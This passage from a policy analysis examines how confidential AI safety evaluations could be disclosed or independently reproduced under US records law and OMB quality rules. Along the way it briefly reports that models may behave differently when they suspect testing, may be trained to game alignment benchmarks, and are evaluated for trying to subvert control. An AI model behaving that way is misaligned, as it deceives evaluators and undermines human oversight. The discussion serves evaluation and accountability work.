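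Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. Chemical plant operators had to give EPA estimates of how far a worst-case accident would spread and how many people it could reach. In 1999, after security officials warned that terrorists could use the estimates to choose targets, Congress restricted their release. The government then opened reading rooms where the public could look at the estimates but not copy them. Reading rooms might work for some AI material, such as a long protocol or a large set of scored answers, but they would work badly for a short jailbreak prompt, which a visitor could memorise.

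A hazard exception could also exempt most of what the rule is meant to disclose. The tests that matter most to a risk estimate are often the most dangerous to describe, and a developer with an embarrassing result would have a strong incentive to call it hazardous. But publishing a test's numerical results is usually much safer than publishing its content. Readers can learn that a model gave usable answers to 40 of 100 questions about toxins without seeing any of the answers. So an exception could cover questions, answers and working prompts while leaving success rates, sample sizes and error estimates public. Some cases would be hard, such as a score on a narrowly defined task that reveals which route to a weapon a model has mastered.

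### Current AI laws and bills

Lawmakers have so far not copied the pesticide model. California, New York, the European Union and the sponsors of the main federal bill have chosen to require some publication but to let developers remove commercial secrets, even from the safety results.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect the following January. Large frontier developers must publish their framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers may redact these documents only as necessary, and must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it. They must keep the unredacted versions for at least five years, as LexBlog notes, but need not routinely send them to the state, so California usually won't have the redacted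 passages if someone requests them.

California receives reports of critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The reports and summaries are both exempt from the state's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that California may share incident reports with the federal government. The state exemption does not apply to federal records, so whether a federal agency had to release its copy would probably depend on FOIA Exemption 4.

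New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's text closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. If the Act does not exempt a record from disclosure, New York's general records law protects trade secrets and company information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury, a test close to the one the Supreme Court abandoned for federal records.

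The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The companies with the most capable models must also evaluate them for serious risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most summaries of these documents, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

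US Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

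The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the federal government more information than California receives. Developers would have to publish each assessment of a new model's catastrophic risk, with the results. If they redacted anything, they would have to justify it publicly and send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer that released a model only to confidential partners for security reasons could delay the public report, but would still have to send it to the Under Secretary. One clause has developers send officials the redacted report of each annual compliance audit, but the general clause on redactions seems to entitle the Under Secretary to the full one.

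| Law or bill | What goes to the government | What developers may remove from public versions | Must they justify removals publicly? | Can the public request the government's file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, to the Office of Emergency Services | Trade secrets, and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Yes | No, these reports are exempt |
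| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Much as in California | Yes | State law protects trade secrets and competitively harmful information |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documentation on request, and under the Code safety frameworks and model reports, to the AI Office | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | The Code does not require it | Yes, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests |
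| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unredacted reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries and verifiers' assessments, to the Under Secretary | As in California, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Yes | Not verifiers' assessments; other files would depend mostly on Exemption 4 |

None of these laws would routinely give officials the raw transcripts or test items that an outsider needs to redo an analysis. The FRONTIER Act comes closest. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who could see unredacted material and would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The Under Secretary could then ask for the verifiers' supporting materials, which might include transcripts. But the bill exempts everything disclosed under its verification section from freedom-of-information requests. This exemption does not cover the unredacted copies of developers' own reports.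 The bill allows only officials who need to know to see the quarterly summaries of internal risk, and does not mention freedom-of-information requests for them.

Written justifications would help an agency preparing a risk estimate, because developers would have to name the interest that each redaction protects. However, the explanations might go unchecked. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could issue standards for justifications. If the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction in a verifier's report was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. Members of the public could not request a review.

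The bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers to disclose, among other things, the results, methods, benchmarks and thresholds of tests for catastrophic risk. A health and safety rule for AI would open almost exactly this material to disclosure, while the bill's own list of required contents mentions results but not methods. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether California and New York could keep enforcing their existing laws. The July text sets no time limit, whereas an earlier draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

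### Sorting the parts of an evaluation

No court appears to have decided how Exemption 4 applies to a developer evaluation. The classification below is the writer's analysis of the statutes and cases. It assumes that a developer gave the material to a federal agency voluntarily and without notice that the agency would publish it.

| Part of the evaluation | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation code, prompts and fine-tuning methods | Likely protected | Developers keep them private and can use them in products |
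| Private test items | Likely protected | They lose their value as tests once they are public |
| Raw transcripts | Likely protected | Developers publish only selected examples, though some transcripts may not be commercial |
| Details of an unreleased model | Likely protected | They reveal a company's plans and progress |
| General description of the elicitation | Arguable | Many public reports already summarise it |
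| Scoring rubrics and instructions to raters | Arguable | Developers often leave them out, but they may reveal little of commercial value |
| Unpublished scores | Arguable | Developers often publish scores for released models, so secrecy may not be customary |
| Published scores and thresholds | Hard to protect | The developer has already disclosed them |
| Name of a publicly released model | Hard to protect | It is public, unless the testers used a special variant |
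| The agency's own calculations | Hard to protect | They do not come from the developer, unless they reveal its data |

The data whose protection is arguable matters most for the information quality rules, because it includes much of what an agency needs to explain its methods. Whether the law protects this data also depends on industry custom, which can change. If laws like SB 53 lead every major developer to publish its scores on biological weapons tests, a company that withholds a similar score will find it harder to argue that such information is customarily private. That argument could become easier if developers began to publish less.

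An agency can still ask a developer for permission to release the evaluation data that is likely protected. Agencies already notify companies before releasing information that may be confidential, and a developer can consent to the release of a transcript or a rubric even though the law would let it object. If the agency never asks, a critic can fairly say that the agency's choice, not the law, kept the material out of the record.

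Exemption 4 protection also does not prove that an agency has the kind of compelling interest OMB described in 2002. OMB wrote its guidelines and its April 2019 memorandum before *Argus Leader*, when agencies generally had to show some harm to withhold information that companies were required to submit. A challenger could therefore accept that the agency may not release the tests of a retired model but argue that releasing them would harm nobody, so secrecy is a weak justification for a result outsiders cannot reproduce. The agency could answer that the memorandum directs agencies to respect legal protections for confidential business information, whatever their current scope. The agency would have the stronger argument on whether it must publish the tests, but it would still owe the public robustness checks.

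## Whether approved outsiders can reproduce a confidential result

OMB's guidelines allow an agency that cannot publish a developer's test to ask a qualified outsider to reproduce the result in confidence. OMB's example comes from air pollution research, and people who want to use confidential evidence have to show that this approach would also work for AI. It should work for many AI results, as long as the developer keeps good records and lets the outsider see them. But developers granted most of their outside access in 2026 for broader investigations rather than for checks of particular numbers.

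### The air pollution reanalysis

The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years, and the American Cancer Society (ACS) study followed 552,138 adults from 1982 to 1989. Both found higher death rates in cities with more fine particles in the air. When critics demanded the confidential data behind EPA's 1997 standards, Harvard and the ACS instead asked for an independent reanalysis, which the Health Effects Institute published as *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000).

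Harvard and the ACS agreed to open their data to whichever team the institute chose through a competition, so they did not pick the people who checked their work. The institute's expert panel selected a group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. A separate panel then reviewed the group's findings, and the institute published the analysis with comments from the original researchers.

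Krewski's team began by auditing a sample of the original records. It found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included participants, but correcting them did not materially change the results. The team could not audit the air quality data behind the ACS study, so it built a substitute dataset from historical measurements, which produced essentially the same results. It also repeated the original calculations with the same data and statistical methods.

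| Study | Difference in fine particles between cities | Original relative risk of death | Relative risk in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.17 | 1.18 |

A relative risk of 1.26 means the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. OMB cited this reanalysis as a precedent, so differences as small as those in the table presumably fall within the imprecision OMB accepts.

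The team then changed the assumptions, as an agency would in one of OMB's robustness checks. Most changes made little difference. But when the team allowed for the general fall in particle levels during the Six Cities study, the association with deaths dropped substantially, though it stayed positive and statistically significant. In the ACS data, the effect shrank when the team accounted for sulfur dioxide, or for the tendency of nearby cities to have similar pollution and death rates. The public learned these results without seeing anyone's medical records.

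### Recomputing a score and rerunning a test

Krewski's team reproduced the calculation without recruiting new participants and waiting 14 years to see how many died. OMB's definition requires only this kind of reproduction. The equivalent for AI is to recompute a developer's score from the saved transcripts, using the developer's rubric. The developer has to keep the transcripts and record which version of an AI judge, if any, did the scoring. If that judge is no longer available, human raters could rescore a sample.

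Recomputing the result would catch arithmetic mistakes, missing attempts and lenient scoring. It might also reveal that the testers had used weak prompts, but not how much better the model would have done with strong ones. To find that out, the outsider has to rerun the test, which Krewski's team never had to do.

One difficulty is random variation. Models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same model can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Two honest runs would differ by more than 7 points about a third of the time. With 100 attempts at every question instead of one, the standard deviation falls to about half a point. (A model that always solves the same 40 questions and always fails the rest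 would not vary at all.)

Random variation mostly makes a rerun more expensive. An agency could agree with the outsider beforehand on the number of attempts and on how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce. The developer would have to cooperate, though. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how fast outsiders can query a public model may leave them with too few attempts for a statistically significant result. They also note that evaluators can reduce the variance if they can see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each word.

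A developer may also retire the model before anyone repeats the test. Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to superseded models important for replication, partly because it stops developers from disclosing only their best runs. This problem should be easier to solve than in air pollution research, where study participants age and move away. A developer that stores a model's weights and software can restore the tested version years later. An agency could make such storage a condition of citing the study.

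Undisclosed elicitation is more troublesome, because an outsider with the wrong setup may get a different score and have no way of knowing why. OpenAI explains that the software around a model, which it calls the harness, can change how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. It wants evaluation reports to describe the setup and the claim the setup was meant to test. A developer that won't publish its harness could still share it with an outsider under a confidentiality agreement. Developers have some reason to hesitate because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, an evaluator that works for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them.

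Uplift studies are the hardest to rerun. The original volunteers have already seen the task, so the developer has to recruit new ones and pay experts to score their answers. A control group with internet access will probably have better free tools a year later, so the same model may show less uplift even if the original study was correct.

OMB does not require anyone to repeat such a study, because agencies can exempt original data, such as the volunteers' answers, from having to be reproduced. A statistician could still recompute the uplift from those answers, just as Krewski's team worked from the records of people nobody could follow a second time.

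Some models change their behaviour when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), cites its joint work with OpenAI as evidence that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. An outsider could still reproduce a confidential result, because a model that recognises a test in March will probably recognise it again in June and behave well both times. But the score would reveal little about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

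### Why a reproduced number may still mismeasure the risk

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic based this argument partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing response as negative, and it also found a deeper problem with the same evidence.

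A statistician with the survey forms could have caught that. But METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk even when correctly counted, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The reviewers would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone. They accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

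Reviewers who see the same private material as the developer can also draw a different conclusion. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Recomputing scores would probably not settle that disagreement, which seems to be about how to interpret the evidence.

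For some risks, there is no agreed test to reproduce yet. According to Cotra, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether models have been trained to game those benchmarks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

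The air pollution reanalysis had a similar limit. Krewski's team confirmed the relative risks almost exactly but could not attribute the extra deaths to fine particles alone. The institute's reviewers cautioned that no single epidemiologic study can establish a cause. An agency that cites a successful reproduction would still need separate evidence that the test measures the harm the agency is estimating.

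### What evaluators can see and publish

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the broader arrangement, which gives a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that it cannot veto publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, on less generous terms.

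Three weeks after that announcement, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's list, quoted in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic supplied training metrics, the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of the speedup and forecasts for a future model. It also let METR interview staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

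The public got that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

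Redactions have sometimes kept less from readers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

METR produced the twofold figure, so an agency that wanted to cite it could not also count METR as the outsider who reproduced it. The agency would need another qualified party with the same access. The figure would still have more support than a developer's own claim, because an independent group has examined the data, but that examination is closer to peer review than to reproduction.

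OpenAI took a narrower approach. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Each works on an agreed question, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. The details for OpenAI come largely from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

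| Agreement | Scope | Data seen | Redaction rights | Publication rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Assessments of risk from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like access to internal tools and information | Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, over four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, which can explain how cuts affected the conclusions |
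| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | METR publishes, subject to possible delays |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, over six weeks | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts | OpenAI can request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce has editorial control but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
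| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's pilot comes closest to what Krewski's team did, because its staff can read transcripts from earlier evaluation runs and try their own tests, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts no payment. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a federal agency would have to ask OpenAI for them.

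Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

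The White House accord of September 2026 should bring outside auditors into other companies. Anthropic, a signatory, summarises the pledge as partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording sets no minimum for the auditors' scope, the data they see or what they can publish, and no limit on what a company can redact. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's November agreements satisfy the accord. If so, a company can comply without letting anyone reproduce a dangerous-capability score.

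Confidentiality is probably not the main obstacle. METR's policy (2026) has six levels of secrecy, and at the most restricted, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, which they discuss by codename. That is the kind of protection OMB expects from a qualified party. A bigger difference from the Health Effects Institute's arrangement is that AI developers choose their own evaluators, while Harvard and the ACS left the choice to an independent body. OpenAI's first agreements also focus on alignment and safeguards, so none would check an uplift study in biology.

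### The dispute over publication rights

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that before these agreements were announced, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence."

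The companies worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The concern is reasonable because training methods are valuable and an evaluator with broad access will see some of them. But another person who knew about past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR's study of Anthropic, which appeared the next month, is an example of this overlap.

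Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said the account was not true of all its evaluators. It said its established partners choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it reviews and approves reports by new firms until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports and said that it normally cuts confidential details, and that evaluators may disclose any large cuts.

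Both sources described talks that were still under way, and one of them thought Anthropic's position had moved by 8 October. METR and Apollo Research later obtained better terms than strict company control. An agency should still ask which terms applied to a given report. If the developer had to approve the report, the agency can infer less from its publication, because the developer might have blocked a less favorable one.

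### How companies respond to outside findings

An evaluator's finding can also go out of date. If an outsider finds a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes it, a federal risk estimate that still counts the flaw will be too high. The estimate will be too low if the agency assumes a fix that was never made.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* suggests that agencies will often be unable to tell from public sources whether a developer acted on an evaluation's findings. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the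 company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. They found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

A company might have fixed a flaw quietly or without crediting the evaluator, and the researchers would have counted that as no response. The figure therefore measures only how rarely companies document their responses. The missing documentation is still a serious gap for an agency, and confidential access might help fill it. An outsider who could test both the original and repaired models could confirm in private that the flaw was gone.

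### Tests run by government institutes

The government could avoid some of these difficulties by running the tests itself. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK government institutes. It gave its outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. CAISI now has agreements to test other developers' models before release.

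When a government institute runs a test, it knows which questions it asked, how it prompted the model, how many attempts it made and what the model answered. It doesn't have to trust the developer's arithmetic or worry that the developer left out bad runs. It can also give the transcripts to a university statistician without asking the developer, unless the testing agreement forbids this.

But the institute usually cannot confirm on its own that the developer supplied the same model that customers or employees use. Its staff may also be worse than the developer's at drawing out the model's abilities, especially if they have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Government testers might therefore find little danger only because they ran out of time.

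A government test also does not automatically satisfy OMB's standard, because an institute is not an outsider to its own analysis. If CAISI ran its own hazardous biology test and shared the material with nobody, its score would be as hard for the public to check as a developer's. CAISI might be more useful if it repeated a developer's published test by following the developer's instructions. An agency could then report how far the two separately obtained results differed.

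Government testers also depend on the companies, because participation is voluntary. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant." If government testers publish nothing themselves, the developer decides what the public learns about their tests.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Secure computing can let an evaluator check a score without access to the model. The developer loads an encrypted model into a secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a computer chip. The evaluator loads the test questions, and neither can read the other's material. The chip runs the test and releases only the score and a signed statement identifying the software it ran.

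A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job with mathematics instead of sealed hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which is a short string that reveals nothing about the weights but that, in practice, no other set of weights would match. It does the same for the test questions if they are secret. Suppose the weights are *w*, the questions are *x*, and *S* is the scoring rule. After the test, the developer publishes a proof that the committed model's answers to the committed questions earn the stated score *s*:

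S(M_w(x)) = s

Anyone can check the proof without learning *w* or *x*. With an enclave, by contrast, people have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Neither technique is ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues say both probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

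Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular model got a particular score on a given test. It would not show that the developer sells that model, unless customers could check that the model serving them matched the same commitment. It also wouldn't rule out that the developer had trained the model on the test questions, used weak elicitation, or chosen questions that have little to do with real attacks.

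One proof also would not show that the developer had run the test only once. If the model had a 40 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the developer ran the test ten times and published only the lowest score, that score would average about 32.5 percent and its proof would be valid. The developer could prevent this suspicion by committing in advance to a number of runs and publishing a proof for each.

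Cryptography cannot confirm what happened in an uplift study, because the volunteers worked in the physical world and experts judged their answers. But an enclave could hold the scored answers while a statistician sent in code to recompute the effect. The statistician could drop doubtful participants or try a stricter pass mark, and get a new estimate each time without reading any answers. Krewski's team went further by also auditing original records for coding errors. Someone would still have to read at least a sample of the volunteers' answers to check that the experts scored them correctly.

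## What an agency can show without releasing the data

If an agency relies on a developer's uplift study and the volunteers' answers stay private, it can still publish its formula, its assumptions and the study's main figures. It can also publish the results of robustness checks, which OMB expects to be especially rigorous when the public cannot get the data. Supporters of confidential evidence think these disclosures can stand in for open data. Sceptics object that the public must also take checks on secret data on trust. This objection is weaker for checks that outsiders can repeat from published figures. A worked example shows which checks those are.

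### An invented estimate

Every number in this example is invented. An agency wants to know how many extra catastrophic incidents a year a new model would cause by helping people make biological weapons. It multiplies four inputs:

10 × 0.15 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.003

| Input | Value | Where the agency got it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | Its own judgement, explained in public |
| Uplift in task completion | 0.15 | A developer's confidential trial |
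| Chance that a completed task leads to mass harm | 0.01 | A published survey of experts |
| Chance that the model's safeguards fail | 0.2 | The developer's confidential safeguard tests |

The result is 0.003 extra incidents a year, or about one every 333 years.

The developer's trial had 80 volunteers without laboratory training. Half could use the internet and the model, and the other half could use only the internet. The task was completed by 12 of the 40 volunteers with the model (30%), compared with 6 of the 40 without it (15%). The developer switched off the model's safeguards for the trial, so the agency includes the chance that an attacker gets past them as a separate multiplier.

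### What "doubled" leaves out

The developer could truthfully announce that its model doubled the success rate. But with only 40 people in each group, luck has a large effect on the result. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 40) ≈ 0.092

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.15, from about −0.03 to 0.33. The trial is therefore compatible with a model that slightly hinders people and with one that helps more than twice as much as the headline figure. In the agency's formula, this interval gives a range from just below zero to 0.0066 incidents a year. A standard calculation puts the ratio between about 0.8 and 4.8, so the reported doubling could be a small fall or a nearly fivefold rise.

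A developer that wanted to reassure people could say, just as truthfully, that the trial found no statistically significant uplift. If the model made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. But 15 points is still the best single estimate of the uplift, and a small trial that fails to prove uplift is weak evidence that there is none.

The agency can prevent both misreadings by publishing the four numbers 12, 40, 6 and 40. Anyone with those counts can recompute the difference and its interval exactly without seeing the answers, but they cannot recompute the counts, which depend on how experts scored the answers. In OMB's terms, the interval would be reproducible from public information, but the success rates would not.

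A larger trial would help more than further analysis of this one. With about 120 volunteers in each group, the developer would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of this size. But uplift trials are long and expensive, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. They accept that small trials can still be informative if the report is clear about what the trial was too small to show.

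### Assumptions that outsiders can test

The agency assumed a 0.2 chance that safeguards fail. If the chance is really 0.05, the estimate falls to 0.00075, and if it is 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.0075. The trial did not measure this chance, so even complete access to the volunteers' answers would not narrow that tenfold range.

Evaluators can partly measure this input. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can estimate how much protection a model's filters give by testing a version that never refuses and by switching off the classifiers that block dangerous content. But such a test lasts days or weeks, and the failure rate could jump as soon as somebody posts a working jailbreak online, so the agency would have to say what period its figure covers.

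The public also needs to know whether the safeguards were on during the trial. If they were, the 15-point uplift already reflects them, and multiplying by 0.2 counts them twice. The estimate should then be 0.015, five times the published figure. The agency could say in one sentence of its report whether the safeguards were on, without revealing anything else about them.

Other assumptions are less visible because they are part of the formula. For example, the agency assumes that no one new makes an attempt because the model exists. Suppose five more people a year do. With the model, each attacker has a 0.18 probability of completing the task, which is the 15% rate without the model plus a 0.2 chance of getting the 15-point uplift. Fifteen attackers would complete 2.7 tasks a year on average, compared with 1.5 without the model. Multiplying the difference by 0.01 gives 0.012 extra incidents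 a year, four times the original estimate.

The formula also treats uplift and safeguard failure as unrelated, although skilled attackers may be better at defeating safeguards and have less to gain from the model. Suppose half the attackers are skilled, with an uplift of 0.05 and a 0.35 chance of getting past the safeguards. The other half are novices, with an uplift of 0.25 and a 0.05 chance. The average uplift is still 0.15 and the average chance of getting past the safeguards is still 0.2, but the estimate falls by half, to 0.0015.

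Finally, the agency has to decide what to compare the model with. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI testing institutes, defines uplift studies as measuring improvement relative to a "status quo." The trial's status quo was the internet without AI. If attackers can already use a rival's public model, and volunteers with that model would succeed 25% of the time, the new model adds only 5 percentage points and the estimate falls to 0.001. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it said that other public models could find the vulnerabilities that the jailbreak of Fable had exposed.

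An outsider who knows the formula and the two success rates can do every calculation in this part. A critic who doubts the estimate could therefore propose a specific alternative to the agency instead of making a general complaint about secrecy.

### What rigorous checks would involve

Agencies define their own robustness checks, so what follows is a judgment about what would count as "rigorous" in this case. OMB tells agencies to weigh the benefits of higher quality against its costs, including the cost of keeping assurances of confidentiality. An estimate that could justify restricting a whole class of models should get the full set of checks, because the benefits of higher quality are large in that case.

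The agency would start by giving a range for each private input and explaining where the range came from. For uplift, it can use the confidence interval. For safeguards, it has to rely more on judgement, and it should explain why it set the upper limit at 0.5. It can then vary the inputs together. With an uplift of 0.33 and a 0.5 chance of safeguard failure, the estimate is 0.0165, though both inputs are unlikely to be that bad at once.

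Next, the agency would redo the calculation with public evidence only. Suppose a published study of an older model found an uplift of 5 points, and published attacks on similar safeguards succeeded half the time. The public estimate is then 0.0025. It is close to the original 0.003 mostly by coincidence, because the public uplift is a third of the private figure and the public safeguard failure rate is two and a half times as high. Replacing only the uplift gives 0.001, and replacing only the safeguard figure gives 0.0075. The agency should publish all three results, since 0.0025 alone would hide a large disagreement between the public and private evidence.

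If several developers supply trials, the agency can drop one at a time to see whether a single company is driving the result. If three trials of equal size have uplifts of 5, 15 and 25 points, the average is 15. Leaving out the lowest raises the average to 20 and gives an estimate of 0.004, while leaving out the highest lowers the average to 10 and gives 0.002. However, publishing these results would reveal each company's score. A reader who knows that the overall average is 15 points, and that it rises to 20 without company A, can work out that company A's result was 5. The agency would need the companies' permission to publish, or a good argument that the law does not protect the scores.

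Alternative scoring can change a conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology troubleshooting questions and reported a score of 59%, the same as its earlier model o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked them to identify every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. o3 had apparently improved at a dangerous skill, but the easier format did not show it.

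In the invented trial, the agency's staff might rescore the volunteers' answers and fail anyone who made an error that would ruin the experiment. If this left 8 successes with the model and 5 without, the uplift would fall to 7.5 points and the estimate to 0.0015. Staff could also look for cheating. If two of the six control volunteers originally scored as successful had used a chatbot at home, and would otherwise have failed, the true uplift was 20 points and the estimate should be 0.004. McCaslin and colleagues report that this kind of cheating is easier in AI trials than in drug trials, because the treatment is on sale to everyone.

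The last check is for selective reporting. Suppose the developer ran three identical trials and showed the agency only the one with the lowest uplift. On average, the lowest of three results falls about 0.85 standard errors below the true value, or roughly 8 points here. The true uplift would then be about 23 points and the estimate about 0.0046. The agency can publish a bound like this for two, three or five hidden trials and let readers decide how much selective reporting to assume.

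| Check | What the agency changes | New estimate | Could outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
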